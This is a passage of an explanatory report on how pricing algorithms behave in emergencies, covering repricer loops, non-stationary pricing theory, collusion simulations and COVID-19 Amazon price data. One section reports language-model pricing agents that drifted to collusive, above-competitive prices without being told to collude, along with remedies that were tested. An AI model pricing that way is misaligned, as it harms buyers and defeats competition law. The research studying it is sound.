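Researchers call the usual remedy pessimism. The software subtracts a penalty from its estimate for each price, and the penalty is larger when the log contains fewer examples of that price under the same conditions. On ordinary days this keeps prices close to ones the shop has tried. It helps less in a first hurricane, when the log has no examples of any price under those conditions. Every price then gets much the same penalty, so the ranking still depends on extrapolation.

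### Stock-outs and slow learners

Some algorithms don't change prices in a crisis. In the lantern example, a shop with 40 lanterns sells all of them at $60 on an ordinary day. On the first day of the hurricane warning, 100 people want a lantern, but the shop again sells 40 at $60 because that is all it has. If customers arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, the shop runs out after four hours. Software that receives only daily totals gets the same sales figures for both days, so it leaves the price unchanged.

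The same missing information can have the opposite effect if the software does try higher prices. The shop sells 40 lanterns at $60, 40 at $90 and 40 at $120, so buyers again appear to ignore price. The software may then set too high a price for the next delivery, when the shop has plenty of lanterns and the best price is lower. Recording when the shop sold out, or how many people viewed the item afterwards, would reduce both errors.

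Algorithms that learn from individual customers may also fail to detect rising demand. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (Feng and Rezaeimoghadam, 2026) studies a seller who offers each buyer a price and observes only whether the buyer accepts. The seller finds out at once if buyers' valuations fall below the price, because they refuse. If valuations rise, buyers keep accepting, so the price can stay too low indefinitely. The paper's remedy is to restart the search for the right price at regular intervals, even when nothing appears to be wrong.

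Averaging profits over a long period also slows an algorithm's response. Suppose a bandit algorithm has charged $60 on 270 days and $90 on 30 days, earning average daily profits of $1,600 and $700. The hurricane raises daily profits to $4,000 at $60 and $4,900 at $90. If the algorithm keeps trying $90 one day in ten, the average for $90 takes another 300 days to catch up with the average for $60, long after the emergency has ended. Algorithms that give old data less weight adapt faster, but their estimates on ordinary days are noisier because they rely on fewer sales.

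*Learning to Price with Reference Effects* (Kazerouni and Van Roy, 2017) describes an algorithm that is slow by design. It is meant for markets where demand depends on past prices as well as the current one, as when a discount attracts buyers because yesterday's price was higher. The algorithm plans a whole season of prices in advance and updates its estimates of demand only when the season ends. In the paper's example of a coat seller, a season lasts six months.

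### Repricers that follow each other

Pricing algorithms can also raise prices without estimating demand. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, on Amazon for well over a million dollars each, while used copies started at $35.54. He followed the listings and worked out the sellers' pricing rules, which he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

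Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. With one round a day, a price would double roughly every three days, and a copy priced at $135 would pass $23 million in about 51 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook soon followed to $134.97.

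Each rule probably made sense to the seller who chose it. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere if anyone ordered one, so it needed to charge more than profnath. Neither rule had a sensible upper limit or took account of whether anyone was buying.

The book-price loop happened without an emergency, but an emergency could create the conditions for a similar loop. Two repricers that each set their price as a multiple of the other's will push prices up whenever the product of the multipliers is above 1. In a well-stocked market, cheaper sellers can prevent this if the repricers follow the lowest price. When those sellers run out of stock, the last two repricers may follow each other. Suppose one undercuts its rival by 2% and the other charges 10% more than the first. Each round raises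 prices by 7.8%, so the total increase passes 10% in the second round. If the tools reprice hourly, prices are about six times as high after a day. A price ceiling in either tool would stop the loop.

### Theory for changing markets

Researchers in operations and statistics have studied how well a seller can do when demand changes without notice. They usually measure this by regret again, but now they compare the seller with a clairvoyant one who knows each period's demand curve and always charges the best price. If the lantern shop has ample stock and keeps its price at $60 while the best price is $90, its regret grows by $900 a day. (Most of the papers count revenue instead of profit, but the argument is the same.) A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, the number of periods, so its average regret per period shrinks towards zero.

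This measure counts failing to raise prices in an emergency as a loss. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam use an even more demanding benchmark, in which every buyer pays the most they are willing to pay. An algorithm with a strong guarantee of this sort adjusts its prices closely to a demand shock, which price-gouging law can forbid.

Besbes and Zeevi (2011), in *On the Minimax Complexity of Pricing in a Changing Environment*, studied a seller who knows the demand curves before and after a single change but not when the change will come. The seller's regret can still grow in proportion to √T. One difficulty is that sales at the old price may not reveal the change. If lantern demand went from 100 − p to 70 − 0.5p, the shop would still sell 40 at $60, although its best price would now be $80. It has to test other prices on some days to find out. Testing more often detects a change sooner but loses more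 revenue while demand is unchanged.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *Chasing demand*, dropped the assumption that the seller knows the demand curves. In their model, demand at price p is α + βp plus random noise, and both α and β can change over time. A "variation budget" B caps the sum of the squared changes in the two parameters. They proved that no pricing policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than B^(1/3)T^(2/3). In the proof's worst case, demand changes many times, and each change is too small to detect cheaply but large enough to cost the seller money if missed.

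When change is gradual like this, the seller should phase out old data at a steady rate rather than try to detect the change. One policy Keskin and Zeevi propose tests two prices at regular intervals and estimates demand only from tests within a recent window. Another keeps older tests but gives them less and less weight.

A separate analysis covers sudden changes in demand and assumes that every jump has at least a known minimum size. The seller divides time into cycles of about √T periods and tests two prices at the start of each. If average sales at either price differ enough from those in earlier cycles, the seller declares a change and discards all the older data. Regret then grows in proportion to √T log T, which is eventually slower than T^(2/3). In this sense, abrupt changes are easier to handle than gradual ones, because the seller can detect them. With the constants left out, however,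 √T log T becomes smaller than T^(2/3) only after about 24 million periods.

The algorithm in *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (Jiang and Zhao, 2026) needs less prior knowledge than these methods. It handles both sudden and gradual changes without taking their number or size as an input. The paper's motivating examples include the onset of COVID-19 and the fall in US airline demand after the September 11 attacks. The algorithm mostly charges the price that its current model recommends. At random times it runs tests in which it moves the price up or down by a fixed amount, and it restarts from scratch if the results no longer fit the model. Reliably detecting a change of size δ takes on the order of 1/δ² observations, so the algorithm uses short test periods to detect large changes and long ones for small changes.

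Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity*, use a pricing algorithm that doesn't need a formula for the demand curve. It changes the price slightly, uses the resulting revenue to estimate which direction is better, and restarts periodically to discard outdated information. If the seller doesn't know how fast the market is changing, a second layer runs several restart schedules and gives more weight to the ones that have earned more.

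### Why one large shock strains the guarantees

These guarantees concern total regret over the whole horizon, of which an emergency may be a very small part. Keskin and Zeevi measure each period's loss as a share of the best possible revenue, so a period can add at most 1 to regret. Over 1,000 days, √T is about 32 and T^(2/3) is 100, while a five-day emergency can add at most 5. An algorithm could therefore lose every sale during the emergency and still meet its guarantee.

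The timing of tests also suits long horizons better than short emergencies. If the lantern shop reprices hourly and plans for 10,000 hours, the burst-detection method, with the multiplier in its formula set to 1, runs in cycles of about 100 hours and tests prices during the first 20. The method ignores sales outside the tests, so a storm that arrives just after them would have no effect on it for the next 80 hours, though a manager would notice the empty shelves well before then.

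A large shock is often easy to detect. If the lantern shop's daily sales normally vary with a standard deviation of 10, a jump from 40 to 100 is obvious on the first day. Estimating the new sensitivity to price takes longer. Selling for four days at $60 and four at $70 would give an estimate of the demand curve's slope, whose true value is −1, with a standard error of 0.71. Replacing $70 with $90 would reduce the error to 0.24, but $90 is a 50% increase. Once a 10% cap is in force, a sale at $70 or $90 could be illegal.

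The theorems also have to assume some limit on how much demand can change. Yang and colleagues note that no algorithm can keep regret low if demand may change arbitrarily. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam assume that the seller knows an upper bound on the change in advance. A shop could estimate such a bound from ordinary seasons, but demand may change by more than that in a once-in-a-century flood.

Several of the models also assume that the best price always lies inside a range the seller fixed beforehand. Jiang and Zhao correctly point out that a suitable range exists whenever demand is bounded, but the seller has to choose it before the shock. If the lantern shop's range is $40 to $80, the algorithm can't charge $90 or $120, and the guarantee no longer holds. Widening the range restores the guarantee but also raises the highest price the algorithm can set by mistake. A shop that expects hurricanes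 is probably better off with the narrow range, even if it gives up some lawful profit.

Disasters also tend to break other assumptions. The models in all three 2026 papers leave out stock limits, so they don't cover the case in which the best lantern price is $120. Jiang and Zhao let demand change but assume that the mix of customers and products stays the same, whereas an evacuation changes who is shopping. Yang and colleagues assume that the market changes independently of the seller's prices, which is false if a rival's repricer responds to every price change, as bordeebook's did.

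## How do learning algorithms price through shocks in simulation?

Simulations can drop some of the assumptions behind these guarantees. Researchers can put two learning algorithms in the same market, change demand, and compare the resulting prices with theoretical predictions. Average prices hardly moved in some simulated markets, rose with demand in others, and in one common case fell when demand was high.

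How the software prices through a shock depends largely on whether it has trained on similar shocks. Suppose a simulated lantern shop has a hurricane every tenth week. After enough simulated years, the software has trained on thousands of hurricane days, and the next hurricane is a *recurring shock*. If the software has trained only on ordinary weeks, its first hurricane is an *unseen shock*, a case of distribution shift. A real seller's first major disaster is an unseen shock, but most of the simulations test recurring ones.

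### Prices that hardly moved

*How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion* (Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares four algorithms in markets with two sellers. Q-learning, described earlier, keeps a table of values. Double DQN replaces the table with a neural network, and DDPG uses neural networks to pick any price in a range instead of one from a list. Particle swarm optimisation keeps ten candidate prices and, each round, moves them towards the candidates that have earned the most.

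The team used three standard models of demand. In the Logit model, each buyer chooses one of the two products or neither, with probabilities that depend on the prices. In the Hotelling model, buyers live along a street with a seller at each end and weigh price against distance. In the linear model, a seller's sales fall at a constant rate as its own price rises and grow at a constant rate as its rival's price rises.

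Each seller's demand also had a random component z, which followed the rule zₜ = ρzₜ₋₁ + a fresh random draw. The closer ρ is to 1, the longer a shock lasts. With ρ = 0.9, about half of a shock remains after six or seven periods. The software never observed z. It received only prices and profits, and the team measured its average price over the last 1,000 of 10,000 periods. These are the averages in the Logit market when each algorithm competed against a copy of itself:

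| | No shocks | Small, lasting shocks | Large, brief shocks | Large, lasting shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| Double DQN | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| DDPG | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| Particle swarm | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 1.54 | 1.80 | 1.91 |

The benchmark is the price at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. It rises with the shocks even though good and bad draws are equally likely. A good draw might double a product's weight in buyers' choices and an equally bad one might halve it, so the average weight would be 1.25 times the original. With large, lasting shocks, the benchmark was 30% higher than without shocks. Q-learning's average price was only 2% higher, and DDPG's was lower.

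Buyers gained from this. In the Q-learning market with large, lasting shocks, consumer surplus (the value buyers got beyond what they paid) was 62% above the competitive level. Sravon and colleagues warn that such gains may disappear as algorithms become more adaptive. They also suggest that the algorithms performed better under small, lasting shocks because gradual changes are easier to learn. But prices under those shocks were almost identical to prices without shocks, so the gap was probably smaller only because the benchmark moved less.

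In the other two markets, average prices rose by at most 8%, and the main differences were in profits. The paper's profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Under large, lasting shocks, Q-learning's index fell from 0.36 to −2.99 in the Logit market, but rose from 0.44 to 0.49 in the Hotelling market and from 0.04 to 1.31 in the linear one. The linear market's increase amounts to less than 3% of profit, because monopoly profit there is only about 2% above competitive profit by the paper's formulas.

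These results are weak evidence that learning algorithms would hold prices down in an emergency. The two sellers drew their shocks separately, whereas a hurricane raises demand at every shop in town. An average over 1,000 periods could hide prices that rose in good periods and fell in bad ones. The runs were also short, so Q-learning was still setting about a quarter of its prices at random during the periods the team measured.

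Differences between algorithms in this study may not generalise either. Without shocks, Double DQN's Logit prices were slightly above Q-learning's, and DDPG's were the highest. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the reverse in stable markets. Their neural-network algorithms generally settled close to the competitive price, while tabular Q-learning tended to stay further above it.

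### When the software can observe demand

Real shops often know from page views or a weather forecast that demand is high. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated sellers that have this information. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, and all buyers go to the cheaper seller. Total demand at price p is 6 − p in quiet periods and 10 − p in busy ones, and the two are equally likely. Both sellers use Q-learning and can charge prices from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. The state consists of the two sellers' previous prices and whether the current period is busy.

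A monopolist would charge 3 in quiet periods and 5 in busy ones. Competition should bring the price down to 0 or 0.5 in both. Ye ran 1,000 sessions for each of several values of the discount factor γ, the weight given to later profits, and looked at the prices once learning had settled.

With γ at 0.96, the most common outcome was for both sellers to charge the same constant price regardless of demand. This happened in 49% of sessions, and the price averaged 2.66. The sellers kept it high without communicating. If one undercut the other, both dropped to low prices for several periods and then abruptly returned to the original price, which made undercutting unprofitable on average.

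This arrangement should have been harder to sustain in busy periods, when a seller that undercuts captures a larger market. An undercut of 0.5 did pay off more often in busy periods (31% of the time) than in quiet ones (17%), but on average the seller still lost more from the low prices that followed than it had gained.

Ye attributes the constant price to the information in the software's state, which includes the last period's prices but not its demand. A given pair of prices therefore leads to the same next move whether the last period was quiet or busy. A single price is the simplest pattern that such software can learn. When Ye added the previous period's demand to the state, higher prices in busy periods became the most common response to high demand, occurring in 57.3% of sessions.

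Even without the extra memory, 28% of sessions at γ = 0.96 ended with prices that rose with demand. Prices in those sessions averaged 2.11 in quiet periods and 2.96 in busy ones, a 40% increase with no change in costs. If the quiet price were the legal baseline, that would be four times the increase that a 10% cap allows.

With γ at 0.76, the software gave less weight to future losses, and the most common pattern reversed. In about half of the sessions, prices averaged 2.11 in quiet periods and 1.05 in busy ones. Undercutting a rival brings the largest immediate gain when the market is large, so the sellers could not sustain a high price then. In 1986, the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner predicted such price wars during booms.

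This pattern depends on both sellers observing demand. When only one could, the other's software could not distinguish a busy-period price from an attempt to undercut it, and responded with low prices. The most common outcome was then a constant price, and profits were 43% lower. In a real emergency, one seller may have a weather feed or data on rivals' stock while its competitor has neither, so the result could depend as much on the mix of tools in the market as on any single tool.

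The constant price was still not good for buyers, because it was always high. Since it never rose, it would not violate a law that compares emergency prices with earlier ones. The simulation also left out shortages, which are when the most profitable price rises furthest, because each seller could supply the whole market even in busy periods.

Shocks were also common in training. Sessions took an average of 2.3 million periods to settle, and about half of those periods were busy. The software also had the odds of a busy period from the start. In separate sessions where demand never changed, sellers trained only in quiet conditions settled on a price of 2.15, and those trained only in busy conditions settled on 3.09. The constant price of 2.66 came from long training in both conditions, which a shop's software won't have had before its first disaster.

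### A delivery platform in a lockdown

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Platform Behavior under Market Shocks*, simulated a food-delivery platform instead of competing shops. Ten buyers order from ten restaurants over twelve periods of roughly a month each, either directly or through the platform. A lockdown makes ordering directly harder, so buyers and restaurants come to depend on the platform. The restaurants' prices stay fixed, but the platform sets three fees: a subscription for buyers, a subscription for restaurants and a commission on each order. A deep reinforcement learning algorithm chooses these fees to maximise revenue, and its inputs include the current severity of the lockdown.

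With no regulation, the platform learned to raise its fees during the lockdown. The market as a whole was still better off than without a platform, because few orders would otherwise have been placed. But slightly more restaurants went bankrupt, 57% on average compared with 55% without a platform, and among the cheapest the rate rose from 52% to 81%. Restaurants with unusual food did better, because the platform introduced them to new customers.

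Limits on a single fee mostly moved the cost elsewhere. Under a 20% tax on commission revenue, the platform lowered its commission and raised subscription fees. It also raised subscription fees under a 10% cap on commissions. Wang and colleagues point to a real case that looks similar. The day after Jersey City enforced a 10% cap on delivery platforms' fees, Uber Eats added a $3 delivery charge for customers and reduced restaurants' delivery areas.

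Two broader rules worked better. The first capped all three fees. The platform charged the maximum for nearly everything, but overall welfare no longer fell after the lockdown. The second froze the fees at the levels a revenue-maximising platform had chosen in a market without shocks, so the platform could change only which restaurant it recommended for each order.

Under the freeze, the learned policy tended to send orders to restaurants that had earned little so far. With fees fixed at a fairly low level, the platform made more money by keeping many restaurants subscribed. The team compared this with a platform that had the same frozen fees but always recommended the restaurant that suited the buyer best:

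| | Best match for the buyer | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|
| Platform revenue | 242 | 261 |
| Total welfare | 973 | 989 |
| Restaurants that closed | 44% | 34% |
| Cheapest restaurants that closed | 86% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues favour the freeze because a regulator wouldn't need to work out the right level for each fee. They don't show that it works better than a cap on everything, and the two rules were similar. The caps were 2 for each subscription and 10% for commissions, while the frozen fees were 1.2 for buyers' subscriptions, 2 for restaurants' subscriptions and 10% for commissions. The freeze also did little for the cheapest restaurants, most of which still closed.

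The simulated platform also could not prepare for the freeze, because the frozen fees came from a separate market with no shock. A real platform that expected a freeze could raise its fees when a storm or epidemic was first forecast, just as a shop can raise its baseline price before a governor's declaration.

The team trained the platform's algorithm on simulated years that each included a lockdown. The timing and severity varied, but every year began and ended with a normal period. The team then tested the policy on new simulated years of the same kind. The fee increases therefore show what a platform would do if it had experienced many lockdowns, which is useful for judging regulations but provides little evidence about the spring of 2020.

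### A shock that comes only once

The study most directly about gouging does use a single shock. Sánchez-Cartas, Tejero and León (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Price Gouging. Consequences of High-Impact, Low Probability Events*, let two sellers set prices by particle swarm optimisation in a Logit market. Each seller had five candidate prices. Every round, the software changed each candidate's price by

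v = w × (its last change) + c₁r₁ × (its own best price − its current price) + c₂r₂ × (the swarm's best price − its current price),

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The inertia weight w shrinks over time, so the candidates explore widely at first and then settle.

The sellers competed for 500 rounds before the emergency began. In that round, every price jumped by 1, and the software recorded twice the previous profit for the new prices. For example, if the best price had been 0.25 with a profit of 1, it became 1.25 with a profit of 2. The simulation then ran for another 1,000 rounds, and the team repeated it 30 times. They also tried smaller jumps, down to 0.25 in price and 25% in profit, and reached the same conclusions.

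Prices took almost 250 rounds to return to roughly their old level when buyers saw the two products as quite different. When buyers saw them as near substitutes, prices stopped falling after about 100 rounds and stayed above the old level for the rest of the run. The second case is more worrying for bottled water or batteries, where few people care about the brand. Sánchez-Cartas and colleagues suggest that a round could represent the 20 or 30 minutes between price changes on Amazon. At 30 minutes per round, 250 rounds is about five days.

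The team tested two remedies. In the first, only one seller used the algorithm, while its rival always charged the most profitable price given the algorithm's last move. Prices rose less and recovered faster, but didn't come all the way down in either market. In the second, the software had an extra pull towards a reference price, which could represent the seller's usual price or a level set by a regulator. This also helped only partly, which is discouraging because the team had set the reference to the exact equilibrium price, which nobody would know in a real emergency.

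The experiment simulated an emergency without changing buyers' demand. The researchers raised the prices themselves and put a false profit record in the software's memory. That record could keep attracting the candidates to high prices until it dropped out of memory. The study therefore can't show whether a pricing algorithm would raise prices in a disaster. It shows that once prices have spiked, this kind of software may be slow to bring them down, or may never do so fully.

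Its measure of gouging also differs from the law's. It treats a price as too high if it exceeds the equilibrium price for ordinary demand. A real disaster would move that equilibrium, and a state's cap would depend on the seller's earlier price or the area's average, not the equilibrium.

### Which designs test a first disaster?

The four studies gave their software very different amounts of experience with shocks:

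| Study | Shocks during training | Is the shock in the software's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Sravon and colleagues | Throughout, from the first period | No |
| Ye | About half of all periods | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | One lockdown in every simulated year | Yes |
| Sánchez-Cartas and colleagues | None before the one that counts | Only as altered prices and profits |

Only the last study has an unseen shock, and its algorithm, particle swarm optimisation, searches for a good price again every round rather than learning a mapping from market conditions to prices. None of the four studies trains a pricing policy in ordinary conditions and then records what it charges when demand jumps for the first time. The experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could train the software on quiet periods, raise demand or cut the stock once, and report the prices from the first few days, before the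 software has time to relearn.

Suppose the Q-learning sellers in Ye's simulation had trained only in quiet periods and then entered a busy one. Their tables would have rows for busy periods, but training would never have updated those rows. In one of Ye's robustness checks, every value in the table starts at zero. With those starting values, all eleven prices would be tied, and the first emergency price would depend on how the code breaks ties.

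Software without demand data, like that of Sravon and colleagues, would probably keep its price unchanged at first unless it was still experimenting. When demand jumps, the current price earns more than usual, so the software raises its estimate for that price and leaves its estimates for other prices unchanged. A neural network that receives demand data would extrapolate from quiet days, with the errors described in the previous section. Three reasonable designs could therefore produce an arbitrary price, an unchanged price or an extrapolated one in the same storm, and we can't infer from results on recurring shocks which is most likely in practice.

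### Language models as sellers

A seller can also tell a language model about the law. Language models have general knowledge of hurricanes and price gouging from their training text, which may help them in an emergency the shop has never faced. But no experiment has turned up in which a language model sets consumer prices through a simulated emergency, or in which anyone tells it about a price-gouging statute and checks whether its prices change. The closest experiments cover collusion and fairness in ordinary conditions.

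*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a legal warning. Two sellers run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices repeatedly, and one prompt led to significantly higher prices than another, though neither told the sellers to collude. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the sellers' payoffs brought prices close to that level and removed the significant difference between the two prompts. A new entrant that set prices at random had the strongest effect.

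A warning about price gouging might work better than one about collusion. A seller can't easily recognize collusion in its own behavior, especially if it has never communicated with its rival, whereas "do not charge more than $6.16 for this case of water" is a simple instruction. A warning about "gross disparity" would be closer to Garra's case, since the model would have to judge when a price had gone too far.

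Instructions about fairness can change a model's prices considerably. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had GPT-5.1 play experts who sell a cheap or an expensive treatment to customers who can't judge which one they need. In a competitive version of the market, the average prices for the two treatments were both 8 when the model had instructions to pursue its own interest or had no stated objective. They were 6 and 8 when it had instructions to dislike inequality, and 2 and 6 when it had instructions to care about efficiency.

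The model instructed to dislike inequality tended to choose prices that split the gains equally between expert and customer. In a shortage, buyers may value a generator at several times its usual price, which makes the gains from each sale much larger, so an equal split could raise the price steeply. A shop owner who writes "be fair" in the prompt may mean last week's price, but the model could aim for an equal split instead.

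Training can also affect how much a model changes its prices. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one model on moral preferences and another on rational self-interest, then had them set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The moral model often settled on a price and then made only small adjustments. Such a model might hold its price through a hurricane, but it might also fail to pass on a real cost increase. The experiment had no shock that would test either possibility.

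Results for one language-model seller may not carry over to another. Garra used DeepSeek sellers to repeat part of an earlier experiment with GPT-4, and their results were less like a monopoly's than GPT-4's had been. A useful emergency test would therefore have to vary the prompt, the model and the market data as well as the storm, and include a version in which nobody mentions the law.

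## What happened to online prices during COVID-19?

The COVID-19 pandemic was unlike anything in sellers' recent sales records, and simulations rarely include that kind of shock. In early 2020, demand for masks, hand sanitiser and toilet paper jumped across the United States within weeks. Prices on Amazon rose steeply, and researchers, journalists and consumer groups recorded many of the increases. But these records seldom show whether software or a person set the price, so we know much more about what sellers charged than about why.

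### Masks and hand sanitiser

Cabral and Xu (2021), in *Seller reputation and price gouging*, found that from mid-January to March 2020, third-party sellers on Amazon (independent merchants who sell through its site) charged 2.4 times Amazon's own 2019 price for 3M masks.

Cabral and Xu's main question was whether a seller's reputation limits its price increases. In 1980, the economist George Akerlof argued that employers avoid paying less than a fair wage, even when many people want work, because they fear that employees will boycott them later. A shop might likewise limit its price increases during a shortage because it fears that customers will boycott it later. To test this, Cabral and Xu separated continuing sellers, who had sold the product on Amazon before the pandemic, from new sellers, who had no record to protect. One of their measures of scarcity was whether Amazon had run out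 of its own stock.

When Amazon was out of stock, new sellers raised their prices by 178% and continuing sellers by 56.7%. At those rates, a $20 item would rise to about $56 from a new seller and $31 from a continuing one. The results were similar for Purell hand sanitiser and for other measures of scarcity. Reputation therefore seems to have restrained sellers, although a 56.7% increase is still far above the limits in states that set a percentage.

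Other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Continuing sellers may have held masks they had bought at ordinary wholesale prices, while new sellers had to buy theirs during the shortage. Repricers may also have contributed, since a merchant that had set a maximum price in its repricer in 2019 would have made only a limited increase in 2020, even without considering its reputation.

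Many of these sales took place before price-gouging laws applied. Cabral and Xu saw large increases from mid-January, but Washington State did not declare an emergency until 29 February, and Florida did so on 1 March. Where the law uses the seller's price immediately before the proclamation as the baseline, as in California, six weeks of increases could already have raised it. The usual comparison was impossible for new sellers, the group with the largest increases, because they had no earlier price.

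Cabral and Xu propose a baseline for new sellers, who could charge no more than continuing sellers. Amazon could enforce this rule automatically, because it knows when each merchant began selling a product and what everyone is charging. The rule requires no estimate of a fair price, but it does require a continuing seller with stock. In the study's data, continuing sellers ran out in early March, shortly before new sellers stopped selling, so the rule would also have to specify how long a sold-out merchant's last price counts. It would not limit price increases by continuing sellers. Cabral and Xu expect it would have reduced the price increases considerably, but they did not model how sellers would respond, and some new sellers might not have entered the market.

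### Goods that Amazon sold itself

Amazon publicly blamed high prices on "bad actors" among its third-party sellers. *Prime Gouging* (2020), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that Amazon was also raising prices on products it sold itself. The group tracked the prices of essential products until mid-August 2020, using Amazon's pages and two websites that record Amazon's price history. It reported that 15 products sold by Amazon and 10 sold by third parties were priced well above what it considered normal.

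Most of the report's percentages are too high, because they give the new price as a percentage of the old one. Gloves that went from $8.91 to $29.95 appear as a 336% increase, for example, when the increase was 236%. These are some of the prices with the increases recalculated:

| Product | Seller | Price in 2020 | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfectant spray | Amazon | $13.04 | $6.99, Amazon's earlier price | 87% |
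| Paper towels, 8 rolls | Amazon | $46.94 | $15.49, a recent low | 203% |
| Disposable gloves, 100 | Amazon | $29.95 | $8.91, Amazon's lowest earlier price | 236% |
| Toilet paper, 8 rolls | Amazon | $36.39 | $6.89, other retailers | 428% |
| Corn starch | Amazon | $8.99 | $0.89, other retailers | 910% |
| Rice, 48 ounces | Third party | $19.99 | $12.93, earlier third-party price on Amazon | 55% |
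| The same rice | Third party | $19.99 | $3.12, other retailers | 541% |

The two rows for rice show that the size of an increase depends heavily on which price is used for comparison. Other retailers' prices are a poor baseline for grocery items on Amazon, where third-party rice already cost four times as much before the pandemic. A product's lowest earlier price may have been a brief discount. The disinfectant spray is a more convincing case, even though its increase is the smallest in the table for a product that Amazon sold itself. Amazon had charged $6.99 for over five years and began charging $13.04 on 19 March, the day after the last states declared emergencies. A 10% cap would have allowed $7.69. The legality of the higher price would still depend on Amazon's costs and on whether a state's law covered the product, which Amazon listed as a carpet cleaner.

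Public Citizen chose striking examples, so its report can't show how common such increases were. *1 Year Later* (Brombach, 2021) used a larger sample of 750 Amazon listings, 50 in each of 15 product categories. The report, written for another consumer group, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, compared prices on 1 December 2019 and 1 December 2020. Prices rose by more than 20% on 409 listings and at least doubled on 136. Amazon itself was the seller for about one in seven of the 409.

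The increases varied widely between products. More than three-quarters of listings for disinfectant wipes and hand sanitiser rose in price by over 20%, compared with 16% of listings for surgical gloves. Patio heaters, which people bought for outdoor gatherings, had the ten largest percentage increases. The survey has no figures from an ordinary year, so some of these increases might have happened without a pandemic. Brombach chose long-standing listings to exclude opportunistic newcomers, but this can't have excluded all of them, because a new merchant on Amazon can offer goods on an existing product page.

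Amazon replied to Brombach that an analyst firm had found its prices 15% lower than competitors' on average, and that its systems were "designed to meet the best available price amongst our competitors". An average across many products doesn't show whether a complaint about particular ones was justified. The description of its systems suggests that software sets at least some of Amazon's own prices based on rivals' prices. If such software ignores competitors who have sold out, Amazon's price could rise during a shortage without anyone at the company deciding to raise it.

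That can't explain every case. On 16 August 2020, Amazon sold a pack of twelve bottles of Germ-X hand sanitiser for $35.38, or $2.95 a bottle. Public Citizen found a similar bottle on another retailer's site for $1.99 the same day.

### Amazon's controls

Amazon's fair pricing policy already prohibited third-party prices "significantly higher than recent prices offered on or off Amazon". A seller who broke it could lose the Buy Box, the offer or the whole account. By late February, Amazon had warned merchants about the price of masks.

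On 20 March, the attorneys general of New York and California called on Amazon, Walmart, eBay and other online sellers to do more to stop price gouging (Dolmetsch and Nayak, 2020, *Amazon, Walmart, eBay pushed by states to stop price gougers*). Authorities across the country had received about 6,000 complaints in a month. A group of 33 attorneys general also wrote to the large online marketplaces (Johnson, Korenko and Milner, 2020, *Are Pandemic Sellers Actually Violating Price-Gouging Laws?*), though Cabral and Xu count 34. On 23 March, Amazon announced that it had "dynamic automated systems" to find and remove unfairly priced items. Cabral and Xu suggest that these systems may have begun operating only shortly before the announcement, since high prices had persisted for two months.

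By June, Amazon had removed more than 500,000 offers and suspended 6,000 accounts, according to *Amazon's crackdown on price-gouging of cleaning supplies made shortages worse* (Soper, 2020). The effort was large, but to judge its accuracy we would also need to know how many overpriced offers the system missed and how many lawful ones it removed.

Soper found merchants who had received automated warnings although they had not raised their prices. One stopped selling about 100 items, including hand sanitiser and toilet paper. Another, who sold thousands of products, received two emails that didn't identify the products at issue. A support employee eventually named several, including plastic food containers, but would not say what price Amazon would accept. The merchant stopped selling products that seemed likely to cause trouble. Reinstating a suspended account could take weeks or months, so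 selling a product that might lead to a suspension was rarely worth the risk.

A consultant to Amazon merchants told Soper that he had heard from hundreds of them and had advised dozens to stop selling such goods. Nobody knows how many stopped or how much they worsened the shortages. Soper's headline is therefore more definite than the evidence justifies, though the merchants' accounts are plausible and consistent with one another.

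Rising costs were a real problem for the merchants. Suppose a merchant buys a bottle of sanitiser for $6, sells it for $10, and keeps $2.50 after Amazon's 15% commission. If the wholesale price rises to $8, the merchant has to charge $12.35 to keep $2.50, because Amazon takes 15% of the increase too. Software that tracks only prices would record a 24% increase. Many state laws would excuse most or all of it, but the merchant could not find out beforehand whether Amazon's system would.

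State price-gouging laws were also a problem for Amazon, because its merchants set one price for the whole country and don't know in advance where a buyer lives. The same offer could be legal in one state and illegal in another. To apply each state's law exactly, Amazon would have had to check the price at every sale against the law in the buyer's state. A single national threshold would have been simpler, and merchants could have followed it if Amazon had published one.

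The word "recent" in Amazon's policy was a further weakness. Most state laws compare an emergency price with one from before the emergency, but a comparison with recent prices becomes less strict over time. If the price of toilet paper doubles in March and stays there, the doubled price is the recent price by June. Brombach wrote that more than 400 listings broke Amazon's policy, but those increases could have complied with it, because a price from twelve months earlier isn't obviously recent.

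### Did software set these prices?

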